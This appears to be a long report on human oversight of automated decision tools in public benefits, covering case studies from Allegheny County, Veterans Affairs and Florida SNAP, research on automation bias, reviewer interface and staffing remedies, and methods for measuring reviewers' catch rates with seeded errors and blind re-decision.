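Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those given it by mistake. The 66% includes the mislabeled cases, so the gap in investigation rates between correctly labeled and mislabeled cases must be wider than nine points.

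They were better at correcting for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. If a case should have carried the mandatory label, they were about as likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low. They showed no comparable tendency to discount scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

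This wasn't because workers ignored the tool. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterward they investigated 71%.

The fault affected only the data that went into the score. Workers still had the details from the call, and they could open the county's records, which held hundreds of facts about the family, including the correct child-welfare history. Most of them had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, but they couldn't test each factor separately.

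The workers may never have realized anything was wrong with the scores. A worker who decided mainly from the call and the records would tend to agree with the correct score because both reflected the same facts. That would still be good news for a benefits agency, since it means reviewers can limit the damage from a fault nobody has found. But to do so they need information that hasn't passed through the tool, such as the cashier's pay stubs rather than the extraction tool's summary.

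The study's 57% is not the share of errors that workers missed. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and a score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model should have produced, even though the model's prediction could itself be mistaken. For example, a family whose correct score was 17 might well have needed a visit.

The results of the visits partly support the workers' choices. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county accepted for services more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Nobody knows whether workers hired after the launch, who never had to make these decisions without a score, would have done as well.

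### Five times as many recorded errors at Veterans Affairs

In December 2021, the VA introduced Automated Decision Support, a tool that collects a veteran's medical records, scans them for keywords and writes a summary. If it finds too little evidence, it orders a medical exam. A human rater then uses the summary to help decide how much compensation the veteran should get.

The VA has a legal duty to help veterans gather evidence, and it breaks that duty if, for example, it decides a claim without a necessary exam. It counted more than 66,000 errors of this kind in fiscal 2021 and over 329,000 in fiscal 2026, according to an investigation by The Beam, an Arizona State University newsroom, published by KSL. The tool's use grew over the same period. It contributed to nearly 300,000 decisions in 2023 and about 50,000 a month by April 2026.

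The VA says there is no evidence that the tool is causing errors. Its press secretary, Quinn Slaven, attributes the increase in recorded errors to appeals, saying that the number of denials veterans took to higher-level review quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. The VA records these errors only when a veteran challenges a decision, so more challenges would produce more recorded errors even if the quality of its work hadn't changed. A fourfold rise from 66,000 would reach 264,000, which would account for most of the increase. That may overstate the effect a little, because Slaven's comparison starts a year earlier than the error count.

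But the share of appealed decisions that higher-level reviewers sent back to be reopened rose from about 23% in fiscal 2021 to 35% in fiscal 2026. The number of appeals doesn't explain this increase, and Slaven didn't address it when The Beam asked.

The tool is only one possible explanation. A 2022 law, the PACT Act, linked more illnesses to toxic exposure during military service, and the new claims may have needed more medical evidence. Veterans may have become better at choosing which denials to challenge. Staff may have made more mistakes as their workload grew. The VA's published statistics don't separate human errors from automated ones, so they can't rule out any of these explanations.

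The VA also cites a different measure, accuracy. Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, told Congress in April 2026 that it was close to 94%, the highest in two years but below the 96% target. That figure comes from a sample of approvals and denials and counts each medical condition separately. It could rise even while the decisions that veterans appeal get worse, because most of the sample may be straightforward claims.

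Employees at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organization, that the tool often missed important details. In a 2025 case, the VA had denied a veteran's asthma claim without an asthma exam, and an appeals judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and his service records. Such cases show that a bad summary can get past a human rater, but not how often this happens.

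The VA could probably settle much of this with data it already has. It introduced the tool gradually, by office and by condition, so analysts could compare similar claims from the same months with and without it. They should recheck a random sample of claims from each group, because appeals leave out everyone who gave up without appealing.

### When the checkers miss the problem

The VA's automation project began with claims about high blood pressure. The VA Office of Inspector General checked 60 of the first 183 and found that staff had wrongly decided 16 of the 60, or 27% (*Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project*, 2023). The automated summaries had left out some blood pressure readings and got others wrong. But the inspectors mainly blamed the guidance the project gave its staff. That guidance differed from the standard manual, so reviewers could follow their instructions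 and still reach the wrong result, as in Michigan.

Each summary carried a note telling the rater to check all the evidence by hand. The note was accurate, but following it meant the summary saved the rater little work.

The VA's internal reviewers had looked at many of the same summaries and reported 100% accuracy. A contractor later found problems in every summary it examined. One of the project's leaders conceded that the internal reviewers may have been the wrong people for the job because they weren't experts in automation. The VA had checked only three of the 183 decisions and found no errors. If the true error rate were 27%, a random check of three decisions would find no errors about 39% of the time (0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73).

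The VA no longer involves people in some decisions about payments to veterans' survivors. Software reads the documents, applies fixed rules and, if the claim meets them, grants it and writes the letter. It sends claims it can't grant to staff. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimates that the software made about 8,100 of these decisions in the year to August 2024.

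The error rate depends on whether legal and procedural deficiencies count as errors. Almost all of the decisions, at least 8,000, had such a deficiency, such as an incomplete list of the evidence, but the evidence in most cases supported the payment. At least 2% of the decisions led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million. In some of these, the software granted benefits without medical evidence connecting the death to military service.

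The review doesn't give a comparable error rate for staff, so it can't show whether people would have done better. It found that the VA used a less demanding checklist for automated decisions than for human ones. The automated checklist mainly covered whether the software had read the data correctly and followed its rules, not whether those rules produced a decision that met the legal requirements. A low error rate on that checklist would therefore be weak evidence that the VA could safely do without human review.

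Recorded deficiencies can also fall even when the decisions don't change. After the inspectors shared their early findings in March 2025, the VA dropped the manual's guidance on long written explanations for survivors' claims, whether software or staff decided them. This may have been a sensible simplification, but anyone comparing deficiency rates before and after that month would need to know about it.

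### Florida's error rate before its AI contract

WLRN reported that Florida's unofficial SNAP error rate rose from an average of 14.49% through March to 14.52% through April and 14.61% through May, before the state signed its AI contract in September 2026. The rise is therefore not evidence of the tool's effect on errors.

Florida's monthly reports run about six months behind, so the first relevant error rates, for October 2026, should appear around April 2027, and the tool may not have been in use by then. Even a clear fall in the error rate would be hard to attribute to the tool. After a court ruled that states had too little time to adjust to new federal rules, the US Department of Agriculture allowed them to recalculate their error rates, which could lower Florida's rate even if its decisions were no more accurate. The number of people receiving SNAP in the state also fell by 22% in the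 year to July 2026, and the remaining cases may be easier or harder to get right. To find out what the tool contributes, Florida would have to use it on some randomly chosen cases and compare them with others from the same months.

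## Working conditions and interface choices that change what reviewers catch

Managers decide what a reviewer sees on her screen, how long she has for each case and what happens when she disagrees with the tool. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) reports that psychological research links automation bias to these conditions as well as to the software. An agency therefore can't leave the problem to its supplier. Researchers have tested several remedies on physicians, students and online workers, but not on staff who decide benefits cases.

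### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees an income of $2,666 before she opens the pay stubs may look only for signs that it is right. If she has to enter her own figure before seeing that one, she has to read the stubs. Researchers call this kind of step cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains that it comes from fields such as aviation and medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

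*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people. Those who used the designs accepted wrong advice from the AI less often than those who saw simple explanations of its answer. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an agency that uses them should expect complaints.

A recent test of human oversight in medical diagnosis went badly. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then on 60%, 50% and finally none.

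The AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, so participants' scores on those recordings are also the share of its errors they caught. Participants who saw the AI's answer first caught 64.6% of the errors, and those who gave their own answer before seeing it caught 52.1%. With 24 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that answering first helped.

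The second group's own first answers did not get worse as the AI declined, so some participants evidently had the right answer and gave it up. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% may have led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that forcing also failed in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

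The physicians' results suggest that an agency could instead save the reviewer's first answer, have software compare it with the tool's, and send any disagreement to a colleague, so the reviewer couldn't drop a correct answer unnoticed. Nobody has tested this on benefits cases, and a full independent decision might take as long as working without the tool. Entering only the pay frequency might take 20 seconds per case, or about 56 hours a month for the invented agency's 10,000 cases.

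### Showing the document or the rule

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which AI-written explanations raised people's trust in both right and wrong suggestions. Showing people the sources helped them accept the right suggestions and reject the wrong ones.

The effort of checking seems to matter. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice only when checking took less work than doing the task unaided. Highlighting two pay dates next to the word "weekly" would probably make checking easy enough to help, but a paragraph on how the tool reached $2,666 probably would not, because the reviewer would still have to find the pay stubs and redo the calculation.

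The screen should show the whole page with the relevant parts highlighted. If the tool crops the image to the gross pay, the reviewer will see a correct $620 and no dates. Hiding part of an explanation to make people think harder doesn't look promising either. In two studies of route-finding and proofreading, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more.

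Caseworkers can check a chatbot's policy answer against the exact text of the rule, much as they can check income against a pay stub. Gosciak and colleagues recommend quoting the rule beside the answer and have begun follow-up work on whether this makes caseworkers more accurate. The idea is sensible but so far untested. The researchers cite work in which citations raised people's trust, and that added trust would do harm if the chatbot quoted a real rule that didn't apply to the client. Caseworkers also need time to read the rule. The researchers suggest that perhaps staff shouldn't use a chatbot at all for questions that settle eligibility.

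### Confidence scores

A low confidence score can show a reviewer where to check more carefully. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that people are less likely to accept a wrong answer if it includes a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", though the effect depends on the wording.

Gosciak and colleagues propose testing confidence scores with caseworkers if the scores are well calibrated, so that outputs scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. They warn that scores may not improve accuracy if people and the model make similar mistakes. A high score could also reassure the reviewer about a figure she should question, such as the cashier's weekly pay.

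They also suggest telling staff how accurate the chatbot is overall. The heart study is a reason for caution, because its participants knew the 96% figure, yet only 12.5% reported afterward that the AI had become less reliable. That rose to 37.5% when the researchers asked directly about changes. An agency that displays an accuracy figure should remove it whenever the system changes, until staff have tested the new version. A specific note such as "pay frequency not found" may be more useful than any percentage, but that also needs testing.

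### Warnings and short training

General advice to be careful can make people doubt the wrong things. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian high school students eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of them wrong. Beforehand, 19 randomly chosen students spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The other 17 read only a brief introduction.

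| | Brief introduction | Text on ChatGPT's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct suggestions ignored | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Only the second difference was statistically significant, but the study is too small to rule out a useful effect on the first. Across both groups, students rejected 69 of 144 wrong suggestions but found the right answer to only 22 of those puzzles.

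The trade-off is much worse when errors are rare. If the behavior of reviewers at the invented agency changed as much as these students' did, they would question about 36 more of the 500 wrong proposals each month, and about 1,680 more of the 9,500 correct ones. Rechecking those 1,680 at five minutes each would take 140 hours. If reviewers then changed even one in ten of them, they would create 168 new errors while catching at most 36 existing ones. That might still be worthwhile for proposed denials.

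Some short interventions have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment in which a brief warning that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data reduced acceptance of its mistakes. They cite another in which a five-minute text helped. Practice may help more than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop on judging and improving a chatbot's answers. Two days later, all 116 solved science problems with a chatbot, with a suggested prompt available for each problem.

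The workshop group accepted 51.5% of the badly written prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. The groups did not differ reliably on the good prompts. The workshop group was also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An agency would want this pattern, with more doubt about bad material and no clear loss on good material. But the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

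Reasonable training for benefits reviewers would be two hours of practice on a mix of old files that the tool got right and wrong. Staff could practice comparing pay dates instead of being told that AI makes errors. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a training module partly based on the experiment with Greek teachers, suggests making the extra check whenever the verdict is negative. It doesn't test the idea, but if reviewers had to open the documents before any denial, they would at least know when to be suspicious.

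### A second reviewer

Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of errors and a second, working independently, catches 60% of those the first missed. Together they catch 84%:

1 − (0.40 × 0.40) = 0.84

At the invented agency, that would leave 80 of the 500 wrong proposals uncorrected instead of 200. This figure is optimistic because an error that is hard for one person to spot is often hard for the next. If the second reviewer caught only a fifth of what the first missed, the pair would catch 68% of the wrong proposals.

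Two reviewers who see the same AI answer are not independent. Beck and colleagues point out that their agreement can make their work look better than it is, because the answer influences both. The second reviewer should therefore see the documents before the tool's proposal or her colleague's decision. When the two disagree, a third person can decide the case, which also gives the agency a chance to undo a false override.

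There is little evidence from benefits work. Chohlas-Wood cites a state that projected, from past data, that second reviews of cases chosen by three simple rules would cut its payment error rate by about 25%.

### Breaks, rotation and incentives

Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business said in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that people who check a system every day and find nothing wrong will stop paying attention. In the same article, consultant Leigh Coney recommends rotating reviews among teams, appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" and bringing in outside experts, who are less used to the system. These recommendations are untested. A drawback of rotation is that new reviewers don't yet know which mistakes the tool tends to make.

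The experiments provide little evidence about how long a review session should last. In the SNAP test, which took about half an hour, caseworkers without a chatbot became slightly less accurate as they went on, while those with one became slightly more accurate. Beck and colleagues found that people spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later one, but they may have sped up just because they had learned the task. An agency could start with a ten-minute break every hour and compare error rates early and late in a shift.

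Paying people for accuracy has had little effect so far. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95, for finishing in the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was small or the task was hard. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another experiment, in which the AI was usually wrong. Payment raised accuracy there from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% that people scored without AI.

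Removing a bad incentive may help more than adding a good one. Elaine Duffus of the information company Wolters Kluwer told American Banker that people rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI. This is an opinion, but a plausible one, because a reviewer ranked by cases closed per hour falls in rank when she takes time to open an applicant's pay stubs, whether or not she finds a mistake. An agency should instead judge reviewers on a checked sample of their decisions, counting wrongful denials and underpayments as well as overpayments. It should not set a quota for overrides, because the easiest way to meet one is to change correct proposals.

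This table gives rough monthly costs for the invented agency, which needs six reviewers. The times are assumptions.

| Remedy | Added staff time | Evidence from benefits work |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the pay frequency before seeing the tool's answer | 56 hours | None |
| Show the source page or exact rule | Little, but the software costs money | Recommended, with a study of policy citations under way |
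| Show confidence scores | Little, apart from testing the scores | Recommended but untested |
| Practice on old files | 12 hours, once | None |
| Second review of 1,500 denials and reductions | 375 hours at 15 minutes each | One state's projection for a different set of cases |
| Ten-minute break in every hour | 167 hours | None |
| Judge reviewers on accuracy | Time to recheck a sample | None |

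Showing reviewers the source page is probably the best first change. It adds little work and helps them confirm correct figures as well as catch wrong ones.

### When the caseload grows

The hypothetical agency needs 833 hours a month for five-minute checks, which is equivalent to a little over five full-time staff, not counting time for breaks, training or second reviews.

A reviewer can check little more than income in five minutes. In the state that Chohlas-Wood cites, reviews that also covered other parts of the case took about seven and a half minutes. At that pace, the hypothetical agency would need 1,250 hours for its reviews.

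Now suppose a recession raises the caseload to 15,000 and the agency hires nobody. Each case gets 3 minutes and 20 seconds:

833 hours × 60 ÷ 15,000 = 3.3 minutes

The tool now makes 750 wrong proposals a month. Reviewers would miss 300 of them if they still caught 60%, and about 410 if the rush cut their catch rate to 45%. Nobody knows how far the rate would fall. Puppart and Aru found that students who took longer accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also ignored more correct ones. That is a correlation, so it can't show what a time limit would do.

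The agency has three better options than rushing every case:

| Option for 15,000 cases | Review hours a month | Time per case | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More staff | 1,250 | 5 minutes | About 2.6 more full-time reviewers, who need training first |
| Narrower review | 833 | 10 minutes for 2,250 denials and reductions, and about 2 minutes for the other 12,750 | Reviewers check only pay on most approvals and miss errors in housing costs |
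| Tool accepts only 10,000 cases | 833, plus 1,667 for manual work | 5 minutes with the tool, 20 minutes without it | The most staff time, or a backlog |

Narrower review is the quickest option to start, and it protects the people whom a mistake would hurt most. But the agency should write down what reviewers no longer check, so nobody later assumes a person checked it. For SNAP, the agency can shorten the list of checks, but a civil servant still has to decide every case.

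Limiting the tool's intake makes sense when its errors are serious or reviewers are already missing too many of them. It doesn't save time, because the other 5,000 cases still need a decision, and agencies generally have 30 days to process a SNAP application. If managers can't find the extra hours, families will wait longer for food assistance, and that harm belongs in the comparison too.

### The authority a reviewer needs

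Reviewers, like the hotline workers in Allegheny County, need information that hasn't passed through the tool, including the original documents and the applicant's statements. They should also be able to phone the applicant, since asking the cashier how often she gets paid could settle her case.

The reviewer also needs the power to reverse the proposal herself, and reversing it should take no more effort than accepting it. Counselors in Poland had to type a justification only when they disagreed with the software. Beck and colleagues found that people reported fewer errors when they had to type in the correct value. The agency still needs a reason for its records, but it can ask for one whether she accepts or reverses the proposal, using a short menu with options such as "pay dates checked, proposal correct" and "pay dates checked, frequency wrong". For a denial, the reviewer should have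 to name the document that supports it.

Managers should promise in writing not to penalize a reviewer for a reasonable reversal, even if it later proves mistaken. They should also exclude time spent investigating a suspected fault from any productivity figure. Supervisors should question a sample of decisions that agree with the tool too, because the promise is hard to believe if they question only reviewers who disagree with it.

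Reviewers also need a way to report recurring faults. If a reviewer corrects the same weekly-pay mistake in three files and tells nobody, her colleagues may miss it in 30 others. A button on the review screen could send the case to a named person who must answer within one working day. That person would search for other cases with the same pay-stub layout and decide whether to ask the duty manager to switch off the tool. During a change freeze, the repair can go through as an urgent exception.

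The agency can't rely on these reports alone, because most participants in the heart study didn't notice that the AI was failing. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the organizations running or supplying a system may be better able to spot such a decline by watching for shifts across many cases. At the invented agency, someone other than the reviewers should compare the tool's daily results with those of earlier weeks and warn reviewers when something looks wrong.

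## Measuring the catch rate and approving a changed system

Comparing the tool's daily results with those of earlier weeks can show that something has changed, but not whether reviewers are catching its mistakes. To find that out, an agency needs to know how often the AI is wrong, what share of those errors reviewers correct, and how often reviewers make a correct output wrong. It has to measure the last two deliberately, because an override rate counts good and bad changes together.

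### Counting wrong decisions after review

Let *N* be the number of cases, *p* the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. Then:

wrong decisions after review = *N*[*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The first part counts the AI errors that reviewers miss, and the second counts the errors they create. Suppose the invented agency has a bad month. Its tool is still wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases, but the catch rate drops to 40% and the false override rate rises to 3%:

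- Missed errors: 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 300
- New errors: 10,000 × 0.95 × 0.03 = 285

That makes 585 wrong decisions, compared with 500 if nobody had reviewed anything. Review only breaks even when it leaves as many errors as the AI made, *Np*:

*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f* = *p*

*f* = *pc* / (1 − *p*)

With an error rate of 5% and a catch rate of 40%, reviewers do more harm than good if they wrongly change more than about 2.1% of the correct outputs (0.05 × 0.40 ÷ 0.95), assuming every error counts the same.

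A higher catch rate doesn't guarantee fewer wrong decisions. If reviewers caught 70% of errors but spoiled 3% of correct outputs, the agency would end up with 435 wrong decisions, more than the 300 it gets in an ordinary month with a 60% catch rate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which people look for cues that something is wrong. In such tasks, people can catch more problems just by becoming more suspicious, without getting better at telling correct outputs from errors. An agency that tracks only the catch rate would mistake this for improvement.

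A reviewer catches an error only if the final decision is right. If she notices that the cashier's $2,666 is wrong but replaces it with $1,800, the household still gets the wrong amount.

### Threat images at airports

The best precedent for seeded errors comes from airport security. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags. The screener presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item, and the screen immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, she checks the bag's image again without the fake item. Airports typically insert fake items into the images of 1% to 4% of bags.

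In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did well on the projected images were more likely to pass the covert tests, but screeners caught a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones. A benefits agency should likewise expect its seeded catch rate to be somewhat too high, and rely on it more for comparisons over time than as an exact figure.

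One reason may be that some test images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on images from a large European airport. The threat looked artificial in about one image in six, for example because it lay at a different angle from everything else in the tray. Such poor alignment made threats easier to find, but the researchers estimate that removing it would raise the overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

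Managing the tests has been harder than making the images. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) program in *Aviation Security* and found that nearly 14% of airports reported no results in fiscal 2013. TSA said this was partly because the test software didn't work with some new X-ray machines, so staff had turned it off for an extended period. A benefits agency that made the same mistake would lose its measurements just when it replaced its tool. According to GAO, TSA issued new procedures for collecting the data in October 2016.

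Local staff may also run tests that are too easy to recognize. TSA hired a contractor to repeat its covert tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than when local staff ran the tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret. This is a good reason to have someone outside the review team prepare the seeded errors.

### Making seeded errors realistic

The simplest way to seed an error is to attach a wrong AI output to a copy of an old case whose correct result the agency has confirmed. Staff change the names and identifying numbers, update the dates, and put the case in a reviewer's ordinary queue. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar practice at the Houston Forensic Science Center, where quality staff design mock evidence to look like real casework.

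Reviewers should know that the agency uses seeded errors, but not which cases contain them. *Blind testing in firearms* cites research in which forensic analysts behaved differently when they knew they were being tested, which can make them look more accurate than they are in ordinary work.

The errors themselves should resemble the tool's real ones. Some of these examples adapt mistakes that *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted in drafts of company figures to test an AI reviewer:

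| Seeded error | Example in the cashier's file |
|---|---|
| Wrong pay period | $620 every two weeks becomes $620 a week |
| Out-of-date document | The tool uses last year's pay stub |
| Year-to-date figure | The tool enters her total pay since January as one paycheck |
| Transposed digits | $620 becomes $260 |
| Another person's record | The tool adds wages from someone with a similar name |
| Misapplied rule | The tool counts a travel reimbursement as wages |
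| Omission | The tool leaves out a childcare bill that could raise her benefit |

Omissions are easy to forget when planting errors because they leave no wrong figure on the screen. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Together the systems found 93, and all seven they missed were omissions. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but an agency won't learn whether its reviewers miss omissions unless it plants some.

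The measured catch rate can depend heavily on the mix of errors. In the greenhouse gas experiment, reviewers caught 82% of mistyped figures and 31% of mistakes about the rules. At those rates, they would catch about 72% of all errors if typing errors outnumbered rule mistakes four to one, but about 41% if the ratio were reversed. The agency should therefore match the mix to the errors that auditors have found in its own cases, and keep it the same when comparing two months.

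It should also replace errors that almost everyone catches. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, catch rates rose toward 90% over the four years, perhaps partly because screeners had seen the same images before. By then it was harder to tell good screeners from weaker ones.

Some of the test cases should have correct outputs, just as airports can insert images of whole bags that contain nothing dangerous. Otherwise, a reviewer who recognized a test case would know that it contained an error, and the agency could not use its tests to measure how often reviewers override correct outputs.

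### Separate results for denials and language groups

A single catch rate could hide poor performance on the cases where mistakes do the most harm. The invented agency's tool proposes about 1,500 denials and reductions a month, or 15% of its cases. If the agency planted 170 errors in the same proportion, only about 26 would be wrongful denials or reductions, and the measured catch rate for them could easily be off by 19 percentage points in either direction. Planting 75 more errors of this kind would cut that to about 10 points. The agency should leave the extra 75 out of its overall catch rate, because including them would give denials and reductions too much weight.

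The agency should also report results separately by the language in which households apply. Reviewers may, for example, find it harder to check a lease in Vietnamese against the tool's English summary. If a language group makes up 5% of cases, only about eight of 170 seeded errors a month would come from that group, so a useful result would take about a year. A faster method is to give different reviewers two versions of the same file, one with English documents and one with translated documents. If reviewers catch the error much more often in English, the agency should look at its translations and staffing before it blames the reviewers.

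### Removing test cases before any notice goes out

An airport can project a fake gun into a live image because the screener immediately sees the real bag again. Changing the output in a real applicant's case is riskier. If the software failed to restore the correct figure, the agency could deny someone food assistance because of its own test. Copies of old cases are safer, though they still need a reliable way out of the system:

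1. Give each test case a hidden code that makes the payment and notice software reject it. Try this with the software before putting any test case in a live queue.
2. Tell the reviewer that it was a test as soon as she has decided, and show her the correct answer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) requires a similar message for airport screeners, and forbids any sign beforehand that a test is coming.
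3. Before sending the day's notices, check that every test case that went into the queue has come out again. If one is missing, hold the notices until someone finds it.
4. Delete the test cases from caseload figures, federal reports and any data used to train a risk model. Otherwise a model like Nevada's, which keeps learning from new data, could learn from mistakes that never happened.

Reviewers may want to phone an applicant, but nobody will answer if the applicant was invented for a test. When a reviewer tries to call, the software can reveal the test and record that she questioned the output. The agency should report these cases separately, because a real call might not have led her to the right answer.

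The EU regulation also requires a named administrator to manage the system's settings, each screener to log in under her own identifier, and the system to be able to keep individual results for at least 12 months. If the airport uses images of whole bags, it needs enough of them that a screener is unlikely to see the same one twice in a year.

### Blind re-decision

Seeded errors measure how well reviewers catch the mistakes that the agency thought to plant. To learn how well they catch other mistakes, the agency can choose real cases at random and have an experienced worker decide them again from the original documents, without seeing the AI's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. Comparing the three answers shows whether the AI was wrong and whether the reviewer corrected its mistake or changed a correct proposal to a wrong one.

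The second worker can also be wrong, so a third person should settle every disagreement, again without knowing who gave which answer. Only about 2% of the proposals that the invented agency's reviewers accept are wrong. If the second worker made mistakes in 3% of cases, most of her disagreements with the accepted proposals would be her own errors.

A simple random sample wouldn't contain many errors. Among 200 cases, the agency could expect about ten wrong AI proposals and two false overrides. It would learn more by sampling changed and accepted proposals separately:

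- Reviewers change 400 proposals a month. The agency re-decides 100 of these and finds that 25 had been correct before the reviewer changed them. That suggests about 100 false overrides in the month, or about 1.1% of correct proposals. The true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.4%.
- Reviewers accept the other 9,600. The agency re-decides 300 and finds six wrong, which suggests that reviewers missed about 190 errors. Since they also corrected about 300, their catch rate is about 61%. But six is a small number, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 77%.

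Re-deciding cases is therefore a good way to measure false overrides, but it measures the catch rate poorly, and seeded errors work better for that. The 400 re-decisions would take about 133 hours at 20 minutes each, so the invented agency could do them once a quarter. When it finds a wrong decision, it should also correct the household's case.

SNAP agencies could get some of this information at little extra cost by attaching the AI's original proposal and the reviewer's change to each case in the state auditors' monthly sample. They would still have to draw their own sample of denials.

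### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 100 seeded errors. The measured catch rate is 40%, but chance alone could have moved it quite a bit. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 100) = 0.096

The true rate is therefore probably between about 30% and 50%. That range may be precise enough for some decisions. Even at 50%, the break-even false override rate would be 2.6%, so a team that wrongly overrode 3% of correct outputs would still do more harm than good.

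Detecting a change takes more data because both measurements are uncertain. If the catch rate falls from *c*₁ to *c*₂, the agency needs roughly this many seeded errors in each period:

7.84 × [*c*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *c*₂(1 − *c*₂)] ÷ (*c*₁ − *c*₂)²

The 7.84 reflects two common choices. The agency has an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (a two-sided test at the 5% level).

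| Catch rate falls from 60% to | Seeded errors needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 385 |
| 45% | About 170 |
| 40% | About 95 |
| 30% | About 40 |

An agency that plants 20 errors a month would need about two months in each period to detect the largest fall in this table, and more than eight to detect a fall to 45%. At the invented agency, 170 planted cases would add 1.7% to the caseload, which is well within the range that airports use. Reviewing them would take about 14 hours at five minutes each, and preparing them might well take longer.

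These figures assume that each seeded error provides independent information. That isn't quite true with only six reviewers, because one careless person could miss many of the errors, so the agency should treat 170 as a minimum.

It needs much more data to judge individuals. Buser and colleagues measured how reliable each screener's score was, meaning how much of the difference between screeners' scores reflected real differences in performance instead of chance. If a test has reliability *r*₁, making it *k* times as long should give it a reliability of:

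*r*₂ = *kr*₁ ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁]

In the first six months, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. It took 159 to reach 0.8, the recommended minimum if a score has consequences for the person. Averaged over all four years, the airport needed 214 images to reach 0.8. With 170 seeded errors a month, each of the invented agency's six reviewers would see about 28, so getting to 214 would take more than seven months. The number could differ for benefits reviewers, but a manager shouldn't discipline anyone over one month's low score.

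In the meantime, the team can still learn from the results. The consultant Leigh Coney suggested to American Banker that companies share them anonymously with all reviewers. He also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are. A group that is very confident about pay periods but usually wrong about them would be an obvious choice for more practice.

### The release test

Before an agency changes its system, it has to test the tool and the reviewers together. TSA once judged its full-body scanners by laboratory results that didn't include the officers who used them. GAO's *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014) criticized this, and TSA measured the combined performance of machines and officers when it tested the next generation of scanners.

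For a benefits tool, the full test has five steps:

1. **Rerun fixed cases.** Staff keep about 500 old cases with confirmed answers, including rare ones and ones that earlier versions got wrong. They run the old version twice and the new version once. The two old runs show how much the results vary by chance. The supplier shouldn't see the cases, or it could adjust the model to fit them.
2. **Run the new version unseen beside the old.** For two weeks, the new version processes the same live cases, but nobody reviewing them sees its proposals. Only the old version's proposals can affect anyone.
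3. **Inspect the cases whose result changed.** An experienced worker decides each one without knowing which version gave which answer. Staff count how many errors the new version fixed and how many it introduced, separately for denials and for each language group.
4. **Remeasure *c* and *f* on a limited release.** The new version takes over a randomly chosen tenth of cases. The agency plants errors of the kinds it found in step 3 and re-decides the cases that reviewers change.
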